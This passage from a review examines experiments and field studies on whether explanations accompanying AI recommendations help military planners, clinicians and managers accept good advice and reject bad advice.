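| Average per session | Easy, no assistant | Easy, assistant | Busy, no assistant | Busy, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated (%) | 100 | 96 | 83.6 | 67.1 |
| Threats resolved (%) | 80 | 76 | 42.1 | 41.4 |
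| Time looking at the simulation (seconds) | 363 | 269 | 386 | 312 |

In the busy session, people with the assistant investigated about two fewer of the 14 threats than people without it (p = .006), but resolved just as many. Eye-tracking showed that they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text and correspondingly less watching the site, which probably explains why they investigated fewer threats.

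On average, participants gave the AI about four yes-or-no replies per session and asked it only one substantive question. Because the AI's reasons appeared only on request, people under pressure mostly acted without them. Price and colleagues add that the task may have been too simple for questions to be useful, because the right response was usually to send a suitable unit and leave it there.

Some of the assistant's answers were unsafe to use. When someone asked whether more armed units were available, the assistant said yes, although there was only one. It also placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water. Most of its suggestions were credible, but a commander who asks follow-up questions to check a plan can get new errors in reply.

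The trial used OpenAI models from 2024, which are much weaker than those available by late 2026, and the assistant did not know where the units were. A better model with that information might well have improved the results. People would still have had to divide their attention between the assistant and the simulation unless its designers shortened the text or put the advice on the map. The trial also had no condition in which people received recommendations without access to the reasons, so it cannot show what the explanations contributed.

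### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Other tests have compared plans without examining explanations. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025), the Air Force Research Laboratory claimed that the first experiment led to faster and better decisions.

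In the second experiment, software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. The software was about as accurate as the people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No staff could read an explanation for each one. One algorithm's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of every 300 options would be invalid, and a person or another program would have to screen them out.

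In the third experiment, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked on problems such as planning a strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. In the Air Force's account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that 48 per cent of these were "viable and tactically valid". The best software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of its courses of action met that standard.

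The experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, explained the limits of this comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of unfamiliar weapons data, and people forgot or misremembered much of the material. The company behind the best tool, however, had cleaned up all the data and translated the narrative parts so its software could use them.

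The 97 per cent is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent covers all the human plans. The published accounts leave out the other tools' scores, the number of plans assessed, and whether the assessors knew which plans came from software. A viable plan may still be a poor one, and nobody played the plans out to see which worked. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

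Even so, the figures show how plan quality changes the job of an explanation. Treat a viable plan as a right answer, and let p be the software's success rate and q the staff's. An unconvincing explanation is a good reason for the staff to substitute their own plan only if such explanations are more common among bad plans than among good ones by a factor of more than

[p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)].

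With p at 97 per cent and q at 48 per cent, the factor is about 35, which few explanations could reach. If staff who knew the ground and the data produced viable plans 90 per cent of the time, the factor would be only about 3.6. The case for overruling the software therefore depends heavily on the human score, which the organisers measured under deliberately difficult conditions.

The calculation changes when the software offers many plans, because a staff that doubts one can take the next instead of writing its own. If the software's mistakes are independent, the next plan is 97 per cent likely to be viable, so the staff has a reason to switch if an explanation makes the first plan seem less likely than 97 per cent to be viable. An explanation too weak to justify overruling the software could therefore still help a staff choose among the software's plans. However, switching doesn't help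 if all the plans rely on the same outdated map.

Henley quotes one participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first but came to see the software's output as a good starting point, though some of it was only "about 80% solutions". The Air Force did not report whether operators could tell which parts of a plan fell short, or whether explanations would have helped them do so.

### What language models miss in a planning packet

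The best DASH tool depended on people to organize its information beforehand. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether language models can do that earlier work. It covers mission analysis, in which a staff reads everything it has and defines the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. Each of its ten fictional crises comes with ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory. Planning experts wrote 1,257 requirements for the briefs the models produce, and a language model judged whether each was met.

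The best of 20 models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, briefs met 58 per cent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when it had to infer a planning judgment. Models were much better at restating the limits on an operation (72 per cent) than at working out what information the commander would need before deciding (31 per cent).

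About 60 per cent of the unmet requirements were omissions, and fewer than 2 per cent involved wrong or unsupported statements. In one case, a table listed seven partner governments, but the brief referred only to "willing regional partners". In another, the brief described the weaknesses of a hostile regime and the plan to protect civilians, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. Each brief also contained three to five mistakes from a list of specific errors, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

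Checking the reasons given in an explanation does not reveal what the analysis left out. If the convoy aid's analysis omits a ceasefire line that crosses route A, its explanation for choosing A will probably omit it too. A better safeguard is a separate list of what the analysis should cover, which is roughly what the benchmark's requirements provide. But someone has to write that list before seeing the aid's answer, and for a new operation that means doing part of the analysis by hand.

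Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have no human score for comparison, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one brief, so it is unknown whether a real staff would score higher than 62 per cent. Four qualified planners who marked the same sample of items often disagreed, and the judging model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. The 3,000-word limit lowered scores, since models covered more when they could write more. The benchmark grades only the brief and does not test whether an explanation would help a planner notice what is missing.

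### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have given serving planners realistic plans, varied whether they saw explanations, and scored the results. The closest studies each lack at least one of these elements.

| Study | Serving military personnel | Compared advice with and without explanations | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | No | Yes | Bad advice avoided, lateness of meals |
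| Druce and colleagues (CAMEL) | No | Only before and after | Use of the AI, game score |
| Price and colleagues | No | No | Threats investigated and resolved |
| DASH 3 | Yes | No | Viability of plans |

The missing experiment could be run with existing technology. Researchers could give planners courses of action for a fictional crisis, hide a known fault in some of them, and randomly assign which planners see explanations. The planning packets released by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues could supply the material. Independent assessors could then play out the chosen plans in a wargame without knowing which planners had seen explanations.

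The main obstacle to these experiments is the number of planners they require. Suppose people accept 50 per cent of faulty plans without explanations and 35 per cent with them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 170 decisions on faulty plans in each group. If each planner judged ten faulty plans, each group would need at least 17 planners, and probably more, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. The planners would also have to judge enough sound plans to show whether the explanations made them reject good advice. If each plan took an hour to study, every planner would be away from normal duties for several days.

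## Professionals in experiments and at work

Doctors, factory inspectors and retail managers have used AI recommendations in more realistic conditions than military planners have in any published experiment. They also know their work well enough to notice a bad reason for a recommendation, so explanations might help them more than they help lay people.

### Heatmaps on X-rays and circuit boards

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations would keep 457 hospital clinicians from being misled by a biased AI. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician was to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from a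 sound model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw heatmaps, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0 per cent accurate.

| Clinicians' accuracy (%) | Sound AI | Biased AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 75.9 | 61.7 |
| Prediction and heatmap | 77.4 | 63.9 |

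The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and the heatmaps reduced that loss by only about two points. That reduction could be due to chance, but the confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2 points) is also consistent with a moderate benefit.

One of the biased models rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, but the model's heatmaps highlighted the patient's bones, because low bone density is a sign of age. Clinicians could therefore see the fault on the screen, yet some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. This is a problem for the FDA's independent-review test, which assumes that professionals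 who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports much more success with heatmaps at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, where 48 workers inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, each shown beside a picture of a faultless board. An AI gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100, and the workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking where the defect might be. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with the same kind of help.

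| Average (%) | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of faulty items that people caught and the share of good items that they passed. People therefore can't score well by passing everything.

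In the factory, heatmaps improved every measure without slowing the workers down, and 73 per cent of the workers who had them did better than the AI alone. The radiologists found no more lesions with heatmaps, and their gain came from raising fewer false alarms. The figures imply that they correctly passed about 77 per cent of the clear X-rays with heatmaps, compared with 68 per cent without. They also overruled slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes with heatmaps. The rates at which people overruled mistakes need caution, because the AI's scores imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays.

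The factory heatmap probably worked well because workers could check it at a glance. If the map highlights a corner of the board, the worker compares it with the same corner of the faultless board to see whether a component is missing. That takes little expertise, and people recruited online with no factory experience gained almost as much from the heatmaps (6.3 points) as the workers did (7.7).

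A lung lesion is harder to confirm, because a radiologist who knows where to look must still decide what a faint shadow is. The cases in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment were harder still, because a heatmap over a hazy patch of lung does not show whether the haze comes from pneumonia or heart failure. The heatmap over the bones gave information about the model rather than the patient. A clinician who understood it would have known to ignore the prediction, but would then have had to make the diagnosis without help.

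Two displays about the bridge on route B would differ in the same way. An aerial photograph with the missing span circled lets an officer see that the bridge is out, while a map with the area around the bridge shaded red shows only that the aid gave that area a lot of weight.

Senoner and colleagues suggest that mixing biased predictions with sound ones, as Jabbour and colleagues did in their experiment, may lower people's trust in all the predictions and so reduce the benefit of explanations. But the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment without a biased model in which heatmaps also added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically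 significant. Another review, *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, reports a study in which explanations made clinicians more confident than plain AI advice did, but no more accurate.

### Written explanations for radiologists

A language model can describe findings in a scan and explain why they suggest one disease over another, which a heatmap cannot do. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written advice from GPT-4 on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without advice. The others received a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

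The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the brief answer (p = .040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

Their figures for the wrong diagnoses do not support this. Radiologists followed 30 per cent of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and between 25 and 31 per cent when they saw the brief answer. They also did not seem to check the reasoning very closely, since they accepted 94 per cent of correct diagnoses when the explanation contained mistakes and 91 per cent when it didn't.

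Part of the gain came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent, so the group that saw the reasoning also saw more correct answers. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this. However, on the cases where all three versions of the advice were equally right or wrong, the radiologists scored 94.0 per cent with reasoning and 89.6 per cent with the brief answer, and the reasoning had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the advice made the most difference. That is fair, but in those cases the groups also received advice of different quality.

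The list of five diagnoses produced the worst results. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63 to 80 per cent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking of other possibilities. Other designs that show several options at once could have the same effect. The house-price display that helped people in Le and colleagues' experiment showed how strongly each fact counted for or against each option, whereas GPT-4's list gave only a brief case for each diagnosis.

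### Whether expertise protects

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared 153 primary care doctors with 623 lay people. The lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, while the doctors had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Everyone saw an AI's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with a heatmap, similar images or an explanation from a language model.

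Lay people reacted to the written explanations much as participants in other online experiments did. Correct predictions raised their accuracy by 13.4 points with a written explanation and 8.6 points without one, while wrong predictions lowered it by 21.1 points with an explanation and 14.6 without. Their accuracy rose overall because the AI was correct on 10 of every 12 moles.

Wrong predictions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues call the doctors resilient and attribute this to their expertise, noting that 320 medical students given the same task deferred to the AI more. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study by Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu says that experts can evaluate an explanation against what they already know, but for less experienced people the explanation may become part of the evidence.

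Wrong predictions could not have lowered the doctors' accuracy much, though, because alone they put the right disease first in only 11.5 per cent of cases. In the two or three cases where a doctor saw a wrong prediction, that doctor would have made about 0.3 correct diagnoses alone, on average. With the AI's help the doctors reached about 33 per cent, while the AI itself was right about 79 per cent of the time, so they rejected much of its correct advice as well as its mistakes.

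In an MIT report, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe says that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. They gained about 8 points less from language-model explanations than from predictions alone, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .27). The one clear advantage of the written explanations was that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI.

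Xu and colleagues called doctors "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. Doctors who saw a language model's explanation before making their own diagnosis were more often deferential, by 19 percentage points, than those who saw it afterwards. But the definition also includes doctors who ignored a wrong prediction and then made a different mistake. Because the task was so hard, the measure partly reflects how often doctors could not diagnose the disease at all. The order of the advice made no detectable difference to final accuracy.

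Experience gave much weaker protection in a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. The radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced. These radiologists gave up correct judgments even though they were good at the task. This suggests that the doctors in Xu and colleagues' experiment might have done the same even if they had known more dermatology.

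### Citations that seem to support the answer

Doctors can check an explanation that cites medical literature. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, answers a question and shows the passages it relied on. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

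The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the 219 decisions in which the doctor's first answer differed from CORA's and one of them was right.

| Doctor's view of the sources | CORA right: cases | Doctor switched to CORA's answer | CORA wrong: cases | Doctor kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 121 | 93 (77%) | 23 | 8 (35%) |
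| None supports the answer | 50 | 17 (34%) | 25 | 23 (92%) |

Doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported a wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues consider this the main danger of citations.

Every doctor saw citations, so the experiment cannot show that citations caused the switching. Chanda and colleagues told the doctors to rate the sources regardless of whether they believed the answer, but doctors who were already persuaded by the answer may have been more inclined to find support for it. The wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been the more plausible ones.

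Advice that appeared to be supported was nonetheless more likely to be right. CORA was right 93 per cent of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question saw support, and 66 per cent of the time on the other questions. In the 75 disagreements where the doctor saw no support, CORA was right in 50. The doctors understandably kept their own answers in most of these cases, but they would have done better to switch. If doctors had taken CORA's side in all 219 disagreements, they would have been right in 171 instead of 141. A lack of apparent support was therefore not enough to justify overruling a program that was right about 87 per cent of the time overall.

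The recent experiments with clinicians largely agree with the earlier findings. Written reasons and citations can make doctors more willing to accept correct advice, but there is little evidence that they help doctors reject wrong advice. Doctors given counter-explanations in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment did better, but these were arguments against the AI's answer.

### Radiologists using AI every day

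Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, watched radiologists at a large American hospital use AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and children's bone age. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgment and came without explanation, which left the radiologist less certain. Radiologists in only one of the three departments regularly took the results into account. They had developed ways of questioning a result and relating it to what they could see for themselves. Radiologists in the other two departments looked at the results but did not use them in their final decisions.

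Unexplained recommendations thus put some professionals off entirely. Online experiments rarely capture this effect because their participants have nothing to do but read the advice. The successful department differed from the others in having a way to check the AI's result against the scan. The absence of explanations does not account for the difference, since the AI gave no reasons in any department.

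Radiologists can also come to accept more of an AI's results. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the AI reported at first, and 12 per cent by the second year. When the AI reported no clot, they agreed 97 per cent of the time.

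A falling rejection rate can mean that radiologists learned that the AI was usually right or that they stopped checking. Suppose 85 of every 100 reported clots are real. Radiologists who reject 30 must be wrong about at least 15 of them. Those who reject only 12 must accept at least three false ones, and could accept as many as 15. Researchers need an independent diagnosis for each scan to tell which explanation is right. Over the whole study period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while the time spent on a diagnosis stayed about the same, so the AI was not the only change in their work.

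### Warning systems for sepsis

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can kill within hours, so hospitals use software to warn staff early. One hospital's change of system shows that a clear explanation may have little value by itself. The 285-bed hospital, in the north-eastern United States, once had an alarm that went off whenever a patient showed at least two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure. Because the alarm followed this written rule, anyone could find out exactly why it had sounded. The hospital nevertheless replaced it with TREWS, a machine-learning system developed at Johns Hopkins University.

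*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians at that hospital who used TREWS in their daily work. Most staff had no deep understanding of machine learning. They came to trust the system because they had experience with it, experts endorsed it, there was evidence that it had been validated, and it left the decision to them. Doctors rely in a similar way on drugs whose mechanisms they can't describe.

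Patients did better when staff responded to TREWS quickly. According to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a study of more than 590,000 hospital visits found that the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. Another review, *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, reports that patients also received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner. But no one randomly assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. A doctor may respond faster on a quiet ward or to a patient with typical symptoms, and such patients might have had better chances anyway.

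Duke University's hospitals took a similar approach with Sepsis Watch. In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), the team that built and evaluated the system argues that interpretability alone does not make a model's use accountable. They focused on defining the problem together with the staff who would face it, building relationships with them, respecting their discretion and asking for feedback after the system went live.

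Staff were much less receptive to the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals around the world have installed. At one large health system, they acknowledged only 13 per cent of its alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (October 2026). In one independent test, only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. It had reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 per cent of cases, but it had learned to detect signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. The figure fell to 53 per cent when testers used only data recorded before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood.

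A faithful explanation might have helped here. If the alert had included the explanation "a blood culture has been ordered", a doctor would have seen at once that the alert added nothing new. But fixing the fault would have required a better model, and the hospital could have found the fault by testing the existing model on earlier data. TREWS and the Epic model also differed in their training data, their prediction targets and the support that hospitals gave them, so comparing them does not show the effect of any single feature.

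A trial in Thailand supports a firmer conclusion about alerts themselves, because the researchers randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or ordinary care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68 per cent of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 per cent of those receiving ordinary care. The trial compared having an alert with not having one, so it doesn't show whether giving a reason with the alert would have changed how staff responded. Only three of the 11 studies in that review measured patients' outcomes or treatment.

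### Clearance prices at Zara

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, uses software to recommend how far to cut prices in clearance sales, but its managers can set a different price. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied when managers departed from the recommendations. The software was designed to maximise revenue, but the managers paid more attention to stock and sales. They followed its advice more often when it predicted that a product would sell out before the end of the sale, which was the result they wanted.

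IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that the study covered seven clearance campaigns. During them, Zara made two changes to what managers saw on their screens to draw attention to revenue. Managers then followed more recommendations, and revenue rose. According to IESE, the feedback had a strong effect on those who had ignored the software most. Managers for countries where Zara owned the shops had already begun to consider revenue, and UCLA Anderson Review reports that their adherence rose only slightly.

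Zara kept the basic calculation as it was but showed the managers the goal it served. This worked because they disagreed with the software largely about what counted as a good price, which more detail on its demand forecasts would not have addressed. The same could be true of the convoy aid. If it ranks roads by arrival time and the officer cares more about avoiding losses, one line stating what the aid minimises may explain more of the officer's disagreements with it than a full account of each route.

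Higher adherence led to more revenue at Zara because the recommendations were good. But adherence is a poor sign of agreement when overriding the software takes effort. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner studied hotel managers who receive price recommendations from an algorithm. The managers find it hard to adjust their prices because there are so many recommendations, according to *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a summary from the University of Salzburg. The price that requires no action will then tend to stand, whether or not anyone thinks it is right.

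### Separating the explanation from the rest

Workplace studies can follow people for years and so show how their reliance changes. The radiologists' rejection rate did not fall from 30 to 12 per cent until the second year, a change that a one-hour experiment with a dozen cases could not have shown. Researchers can also measure the consequences of workplace decisions, such as deaths, hours until treatment and revenue. People at work have other duties and may ignore a system altogether, as most staff did with the Epic alerts.

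Studies of professionals at work have difficulty separating the effect of an explanation from the effects of other changes made at the same time. A hospital that installs a warning system also trains its staff, appoints senior doctors to promote it and changes who responds to an alarm. If deaths then fall, the explanation on the screen is one of many possible causes. Management pressure can also affect whether people follow a recommendation. A manager who knows that head office compares revenue with the software's forecast has a reason to follow its advice even without understanding it. The problem would be greater in an army that introduced a planning aid, because a commander can order the staff to use it.

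A hospital could separate these influences by giving every ward the same alert, training and staffing, but showing the reason for the alert only in randomly chosen wards. Hospitals often introduce software a few wards at a time anyway. Researchers would have to establish afterwards which patients had sepsis, to count both the false alarms that staff dismissed and the true alarms they acted on. If the system were as accurate as many are now, they would also need many patients, because the most important cases, those in which the alert is wrong, would be rare.

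## Surveys of military personnel

Several researchers have surveyed soldiers. Some asked what people would need before relying on an AI. Others described a system, or showed its advice, and recorded how people responded. Nobody has yet tested experimentally whether explanations help serving military planners.

### What officers ask for

*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, by Turunen and Keinonen, reports on surveys of Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. The 134 respondents were 69 per cent of those invited. One question was whether they could rely directly on an AI's "common operational picture", a shared display of where forces are and what they are doing. Many wrote that they could, but only if the system had been tested enough, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand.

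Written comments were voluntary, and Turunen and Keinonen grouped them by theme without counting them, so "many" could mean a fifth of the officers or most of them. The officers also mentioned testing and understandable logic together, so their answers don't show whether they would reject a system with an excellent record if they couldn't follow its reasoning.

McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, surveyed 12 employees of Sonalysts, a US contractor, who had military backgrounds and experience of command and control. When asked what would lead them to trust an autonomous teammate, three mentioned understanding its decision logic, the most common answer. Two mentioned a history of good performance, two wanted the teammate to signal when a problem was outside its limits, and one mentioned explanations. The sample was tiny and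 came from one company, and most respondents had little or no experience of autonomous agents.

Understanding a system's logic is also different from receiving a reason for each recommendation. A training course could explain the logic, as could a page of description like the one in Frame and colleagues' route-planning study. The Sonalysts respondents also agreed strongly that an agent should watch for conditions in which it is likely to fail and warn people not to rely on it then. The convoy aid, for example, would give this warning after heavy rain.

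### What raises officers' trust

People don't always know what influences them, so Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a product at once and works out how much each one matters. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges read about a war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against a powerful enemy. Each officer rated nine versions, from strong distrust to strong trust. The versions differed at random in nine respects:

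- whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space;
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection;
- its precision;
- how far it acted without human control;
- how many civilians died;
- how many friendly soldiers it saved;
- how much it contributed to the mission;
- who regulated it;
- which other country had adopted it.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest number of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest number. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with a person. Where the technology operated and who else had it made no clear difference.

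None of the nine features was an explanation, so the experiment did not measure how much officers value explanations compared with, say, precision. The officers also read how many people the technology had killed and saved, which a commander deciding whether to follow a recommendation doesn't know. And they rated a technology as a whole, whereas a planning staff has to judge individual recommendations.

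The sample was small, at nearly 100 officers, and *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) describes it as a convenience sample that does not represent the US military. A month later, nearly 500 cadets training to be officers at universities across the United States completed the same kind of survey. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Because accuracy is one of the best reasons for relying on a system, the cadets' greater trust does not indicate better judgment.

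Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may support using systems they don't trust. A survey that measures only trust or only support can therefore be misleading about the other.

### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured what people did with advice instead of asking how they felt about it. In May 2025, the study had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, classify pictured planes as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets did ten rounds with part of the plane hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

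In most rounds, the cadet gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadet read that the adviser either had been through extensive testing and training or was still being tested and trained. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. In the remaining rounds, the cadet received no recommendation and answered only once.

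Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with people who had done the same task in 2022, as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. They selected the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Changed their answer after advice (%) | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| Advice from an AI | 6.5 | 12.1 |
| Advice from a human analyst | 6.1 | 11.1 |
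| Adviser extensively tested | 8.5 | 11.7 |
| Adviser still being tested | 4.6 | 11.4 |

The paper's summary statistics show that people changed their answers more often overall, 14 per cent of the time for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers about 40 per cent less often than the public.

The cadets responded to the statement about testing but not to whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was sensible for the cadets to consider the stated test record, but they could not have known that the statement was uninformative in this experiment, where "extensively tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. Their response shows that an assurance of testing can make advice more persuasive whether or not it is deserved.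 The contrast with the public is also less clear than the table suggests, since the statement did affect the full sample of 9,000.

To measure over-reliance, Kahn and colleagues used the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's answer against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of the rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds, so people followed wrong advice at roughly twice these rates. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI, the estimates were 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

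The figures for under-reliance are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. But they counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and they seem to have included rounds in which the first answer already matched the advice. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would have received AI advice about 524 times. The analysis covers 516 rounds, which is close to that total, but the AI should have disagreed with the cadet in only about half of them. If so, a cadet who correctly identified a friendly plane, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected right advice. Schemmer and colleagues' two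 ratios exclude such cases.

Rarely switching was also a good policy in this experiment. The cadets averaged 77 per cent in the practice rounds. If a cadet is that accurate and the advice is right half the time, the cadet's answer is still right 77 per cent of the time when the two disagree. If the advice were right 95 per cent of the time and its errors were independent of the cadet's, the cadet's answer would be right in only 15 per cent of disagreements, and refusing to switch would be a serious mistake. Rejecting correct output from a machine can be deadly, as Kahn and colleagues illustrate with the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

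Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the cadets' lower rate of over-reliance, though they say they can't prove it. Their analysis gives the idea little support, because people with more knowledge and experience of AI were not detectably less likely to follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The public averaged only 52 per cent during practice, barely better than guessing, which suggests that some did not understand the task or weren't trying. The cadets did the task three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar, and 72 per cent of them were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public group.

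The cadets were students, not serving officers. About 45 per cent of the 529 invited volunteered, and they received a small amount of course credit. Their mistakes in identifying planes could not kill anyone. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants, members of other services and officers later in their careers, who may be more or less prone to over-reliance.

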